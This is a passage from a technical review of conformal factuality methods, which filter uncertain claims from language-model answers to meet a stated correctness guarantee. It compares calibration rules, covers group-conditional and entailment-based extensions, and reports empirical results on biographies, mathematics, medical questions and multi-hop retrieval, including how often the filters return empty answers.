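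In mathematics, deleting a claim can leave a solution unfinished. One problem asked for the value of i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵. GPT-4 correctly found that the first and last terms equal i, but it also said that the middle term equals i, when it is −i, and so answered 3i instead of i. With a 90% target, the filter removed the false step and the final result, leaving an answer that ended at i + i⁻²⁵ + i. Mohri and Hashimoto describe this as a partial proof with one step left for the user. In a puzzle about the weights of imaginary creatures, the filtered answer stopped just before GPT-4's first algebra mistake.

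Other filtered solutions are less helpful. In one problem, GPT-4 had to find the sum of all integers that satisfy both |x| + 1 > 7 and |x + 1| ≤ 7. It named −7 and 7 and gave their sum as 0, but the correct integers are −8 and −7, which sum to −15. The filter deleted the claim that −7 and 7 satisfy both conditions but kept the statement that their sum is 0, which is correct arithmetic that a reader would mistake for the solution. Judging each step on its own can't prevent this, because the error is in how the steps fit together. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) contrasts a solution filtered claim by claim with one also filtered for coherence.

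The examples also show GPT-4 adding things when it merges claims, although the prompts for questions and mathematics forbid this. It added the phrase "star-studded cast" to a list of actors in the *Fast & Furious* films, and it added the expression i + i⁻²⁵ + i, which wasn't in its first solution, to a mathematics answer. Both additions are harmless, since the first is a matter of opinion and the second follows from the steps that remained. But the procedure wouldn't catch a false addition, and the guarantee for the merged text depends on there being none.

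### Partial correctness and the stated limitations

A single false claim makes an answer fail, however long the answer is. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore offer a variant in which an answer passes if at least a chosen fraction of its remaining sub-claims are correct. The score r becomes the lowest threshold at and above which the answer always passes, and the calibration is otherwise the same. They required 70% of claims to be correct on FActScore, 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on MATH. The variant kept more claims, but they describe the gains as small.

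Only the lower bound carries over to this variant, because deleting claims can lower the share that are true. If four of five sub-claims are true, the answer meets an 80% requirement. Deleting one of the true claims leaves three out of four, or 75%, and the answer fails. The guarantee applies to the list of sub-claims, not the merged text, so Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list next to the answer.

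The limitations they state apply to split conformal prediction in general. The guarantee is marginal, so if biographies and mathematics problems shared a threshold, the mathematics answers could do better than the target while the biographies fell short of it. The guarantee can also fail when the questions change after calibration, and someone who keeps reusing a threshold from one small calibration set may miss the target. Mohri and Hashimoto point to existing conformal methods for each of these problems but leave applying them to language models to later work.

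## What conformal factuality added to the earlier methods

### The guaranteed event

Quach and colleagues' component selection already offered the kind of guarantee that conformal factuality gives. In symbols:

- Quach and colleagues: P( P(every kept component is correct | calibration set) ≥ 1−α ) ≥ 1−δ
- Mohri and Hashimoto: P(every kept sub-claim is correct) ≥ 1−α

The guaranteed event is the same, and the δ in the first line concerns only the calibration set.

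Quach and colleagues pooled sentences from several responses, but their proof in "Conformal Language Modeling" holds for any sampling budget. With a budget of one, their algorithm would filter a single response, as Mohri and Hashimoto's does, although Quach and colleagues didn't test this. They also defined a component broadly enough to include phrases and propositions. They suggested checking whether a sentence of the human reference entails the component, which is close to Mohri and Hashimoto's test of correctness, but their experiments used whole sentences as components and word overlap to judge them.

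Mohri and Hashimoto don't discuss Quach and colleagues' component selection. The related-work appendix of their ICML paper sorts earlier methods into those for tokens, those for multiple-choice questions and those for whole sequences, and puts Quach and colleagues' method in the last group. It calls that method an approximation, because the space of all sequences is too large to search, and objects that all these methods return sets that are hard to interpret and act on. Mohri and Hashimoto's February 2024 preprint makes nearly the same comparison. The ICML introduction adds that no existing method provides "exact, conformal guarantees" on open-ended outputs. That claim is defensible if read narrowly, since Learn Then Test is not strictly conformal prediction. But Quach and colleagues' guarantee on components is a proved bound for finite calibration sets, and it applies to open-ended text.

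In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), Cherian, Gibbs and Candès credit both papers with methods that filter false claims out of a response. They build on Mohri and Hashimoto's method because it is closer to their own.

On this first point, the advance was mostly in the experiments. Mohri and Hashimoto checked by hand whether claims were true, whereas Quach and colleagues' sentence test could pass a false statement if it resembled the reference.

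### The form of the guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto replaced Learn Then Test with split conformal prediction, which can work with far fewer labelled answers. They calibrated on 25 answers in their main check, while Quach and colleagues used at least 1,500 examples to certify their thresholds. Raising the threshold removes more claims, so fewer answers still contain an error. The table gives the largest number of faulty answers that each method allows when both are applied to the same 25 answers.

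| Error limit | Split conformal prediction | Learn Then Test, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| 10% | 1 of 25 | no threshold passes |

At the 20% limit, split conformal prediction takes the score in position ⌈26 × 0.8⌉ = 21, which leaves four answers with a false claim scored above the threshold. Learn Then Test requires a p-value of at most 0.05. One faulty answer gives 0.027 and two give 0.098, so it allows at most one. At the 10% limit, even a threshold that leaves no errors in the 25 answers has a p-value of 0.9²⁵ = 0.072. Learn Then Test would need at least 29 answers, all without errors, to certify a threshold at that limit.

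The drawback of the more lenient rule is that a threshold's true accuracy varies from one calibration set to another. With 25 answers and an 80% target, the true accuracy follows a Beta(21, 5) distribution, so about 42% of calibration sets produce a threshold with true accuracy below 80%, and about one in eleven produces one below 70%.

Learn Then Test's stronger assurance requires deleting more claims. With a fine enough grid, the threshold it certifies for 80% accuracy is the one that split conformal prediction gives for 90%. Either calibration rule can be combined with claim deletion, so the choice between them depends on how much risk to accept from a small calibration set, not on Mohri and Hashimoto's main idea.

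Both guarantees also average over questions, which later tests showed to be a weakness. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model labelled the claims using Wikipedia passages, and a biography passed if at most three of the claims left after filtering were false. The researchers grouped the people by their page views in January 2023. With Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold, the share of biographies that passed varied between groups and was lower for people the model had probably seen little text about. A user who asks about an obscure person may therefore get less protection than the stated probability suggests.

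Their remedy makes the threshold depend on features of the question. Instead of picking one threshold for all questions, Cherian and colleagues fit a quantile regression, which estimates from the features the level that a share 1−α of the scores should fall below. The fit includes the new question, with trial values standing in for its unknown score, so that the exchangeability argument still applies. If the features record which group a question belongs to, the guarantee holds within every group:

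P(the filtered answer is acceptable | the question is in group G) = 1−α

Exact equality requires slightly randomising the threshold. In the biography test, accuracy stayed close to the target at all levels of page views because the method kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. The method still averages over calibration sets, and the user has to choose the groups or features beforehand.

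A change in the data is harder to handle. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* tested this by calibrating a filter on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 output and applying it to answers by other models, including Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the drop was largest in mathematics. Some scoring functions still met the target with Qwen3-4B, but they removed many true claims and gave different results with two other models. Replacing the model behind a chatbot would therefore require new labels, even if the users' questions stayed the same.

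In 2025, Mohri and Hashimoto wrote a related paper with Areces and Duchi, *Online Conformal Prediction via Online Optimization*. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) cites it alongside other work on online conformal prediction. These methods update the threshold as outcomes arrive and aim for the right error rate in the long run, even if the data change. Applied to a chatbot, they would need a continuing supply of checked answers, which conformal factuality doesn't need because it is calibrated only once.

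### Entailment and back-off

Mohri and Hashimoto name *Conformal Risk Control* (2023), by Angelopoulos, Bates, Fisch, Lei and Schuster, as the work closest to theirs. Fisch and Schuster also co-wrote "Conformal Language Modeling". One application of risk control is classification with labels arranged in a tree. If a classifier can't distinguish a beagle from a basset hound in a photo, the method can move up the tree and answer "hound". That label stands for the set of all the breeds below it, so the guarantee applies to a set even though the reader gets one answer.

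This already contains the basic device of conformal factuality. Mohri and Hashimoto list several differences. The most important is that they replace the tree, which would be impossible to construct for all possible statements, with entailment sets. The other main difference is that risk control limits the average of a loss, which can count a small error as less serious than a large one, while Mohri and Hashimoto limit the probability of any error. Their guarantee is the special case where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

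The calibration rule comes from nested conformal prediction (Gupta, Kuchibhotla and Ramdas, 2022), a method for choosing among sets that grow with the threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto changed the score so that the lower bound no longer depends on this nesting.

Mohri and Hashimoto's theory allows any vaguer answer, such as "Kentucky" in place of "Louisville, Kentucky", but the program they tested can only keep or delete each sub-claim. GPT-4's biography of the voice actor Katsunosuke Hori said he was born on 28 November 1941 in Tokyo, and the program removed both the date and the place. A statement that Hori was born in Japan might have been safe, but the program could not write it.

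*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) takes up this unused option by rewriting claims to be less specific. A simple version prompts Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to make a claim vaguer until it is true. Its balance between detail and accuracy did not match the target level of factuality. Models fine-tuned on examples of calibrated rewriting followed the target better on claims from biographies, writing more specific claims when it was low and more accurate ones when it was high.

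Deletion causes a different problem in reasoning, because a remaining step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* gives an example of a model finding two unknown coordinates, p and q, of points on a straight line. The model calculated the slope in two ways, set the results equal and correctly found p, but then made a mistake solving for q. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed the mistake, but it also removed the second slope calculation and kept the next line, which begins "Setting these equal". Every remaining line was true, but a reader could no longer follow the argument.

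The paper therefore uses a stricter test, in which each claim must follow from the problem, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o makes a graph showing which claims depend on others. At each threshold, the program removes the doubtful claims and then any claim whose supporting steps are missing. The calibration is otherwise much the same, and Mohri and Hashimoto's theory covers this method because it permits other back-off functions and definitions of correctness. The lower bound holds even if the graphs are poor, as long as people judge the filtered solutions directly.

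On Mohri and Hashimoto's mathematics examples, their original filter missed its targets under this stricter test, but the graph-based filter met them, reaching 90% while keeping close to 80% of the claims and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. Mohri and Hashimoto had suggested a simpler remedy for mathematics, returning only the first few steps of a solution. The paper tested a version of this that treats the solution as a chain in which each step depends on the one before. At most targets, it kept fewer claims than the graph did.

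Mohri and Hashimoto also tested whether the filtered solutions were useful to a model. They gave GPT the problem again with the incomplete solution and asked it to fill in the gaps. Without a filtered solution, the error rate was 28%.

| Target for the filter | Error rate after Mohri and Hashimoto's filter | Error rate after the graph-based filter |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 26% | 10% |
| 90% | 17% | 11% |
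| 85% | 19% | 14% |

At the strictest target, solutions filtered claim by claim helped very little, while the coherent ones removed nearly two thirds of the errors. But with a 90% target, 64% of the error-free solutions from each filter contained the correct final answer. The approach is limited to text with a logical order. The graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained loops. GPT-4o also had trouble with long solutions.

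### One answer in place of a set

The clearest practical change in Mohri and Hashimoto's method is that the reader gets one piece of prose instead of a set of answers. Whether this is more useful depends on how much of the answer is left after the method removes uncertain claims, and the later results are less encouraging than the original ones.

Cherian and colleagues tested this on medical questions from four existing collections. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered the questions, GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. When the target was for 90% of answers to contain no unsupported claims, filtering by Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score kept an average of 24% of the claims. Cherian and colleagues used their own calibration, which has an adjustable threshold, so this figure measures the score more than the original method as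 a whole.

Cherian and colleagues raised the average share of claims kept in an answer to 39% by combining four scores: the frequency score, the model's stated confidence, the claim's position in the answer, and the probability the model gave to a one-token judgement of the claim. They learned the weights by repeatedly running the calibration on part of the data and adjusting the weights to keep more claims on another part. They used separate questions for the final calibration, so the learning didn't affect the guarantee.

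They also tried lowering the target for difficult questions. For each question, the program estimates the probability of correctness it can offer while keeping at least 70% of the claims, and reports that probability to the user. A 90% target would have deleted almost all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine, while a 63% target kept nearly all of it. Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates well. Users get a readable answer, but they have to decide whether a 63% probability of correctness is high enough for medical advice.

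Giving the model documents doesn't remove the trade-off. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Rehman and Yeh tested systems that search for evidence up to three times, basing each new query on what the last search found. They used two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on 60 questions from each of three datasets. A claim scored high if some document was similar to both the question and the claim.

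With a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of the filtered answers contained no unsupported claim, compared with 56–76% before filtering. But only 4–31% of the claims survived, and only 10–51% of the answers had any content. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Dataset | Target | Answers with any content | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
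| Natural Questions | 80% | 65% | 45% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 32% | 20% | 74% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 78% | 60% | 90% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48% | 31% | 95% |

The last column matters most to someone who has just received an answer. On Natural Questions, the system met its 95% target mainly by returning empty answers, and only 72% of the answers it did give were fully supported. This is consistent with the theorem, which counts empty answers as correct, but the advertised probability can badly mislead users who take it to describe the answers they see.

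The small calibration sets probably made the 95% results harsher. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 answers, so the threshold was the score in position ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, the highest. A single confident error in the calibration set could therefore set a very strict threshold for every new question. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because each split had only 30 test answers and the labels came from a language model. The 90% results don't depend on one extreme score, but they still show large losses.

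*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* likewise found many empty answers at high targets, even though it gave the model enough reference material to answer each question. It also tested what happens when answers contain a larger share of convincing falsehoods than the calibration examples did. GPT-5-nano rewrote 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers as plausible false ones. As this share rose, the rate of fully correct answers dropped sharply and fell below the target. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the calibration set could restore the rate. When 25% of the true claims in the test answers were rewritten, rewriting 10% in the calibration set was not enough. Matching the share brought the rate back to the target but left many more answers empty, because the scores couldn't separate the new falsehoods from the true claims.

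Larger models were not reliably better at scoring. Within the Qwen3 family, filtering with the 0.6-billion-parameter model left enough information to answer the question about as often as filtering with the 32-billion-parameter model. On biographies, a much smaller model trained only to judge whether one text supports another worked as well as or better than the language models' confidence scores. It needed about one-thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b, an open model used for comparison, for the same number of tokens. Filtering can therefore take less computation when reference documents are available, but at high targets all the scoring methods still removed most of the true claims.
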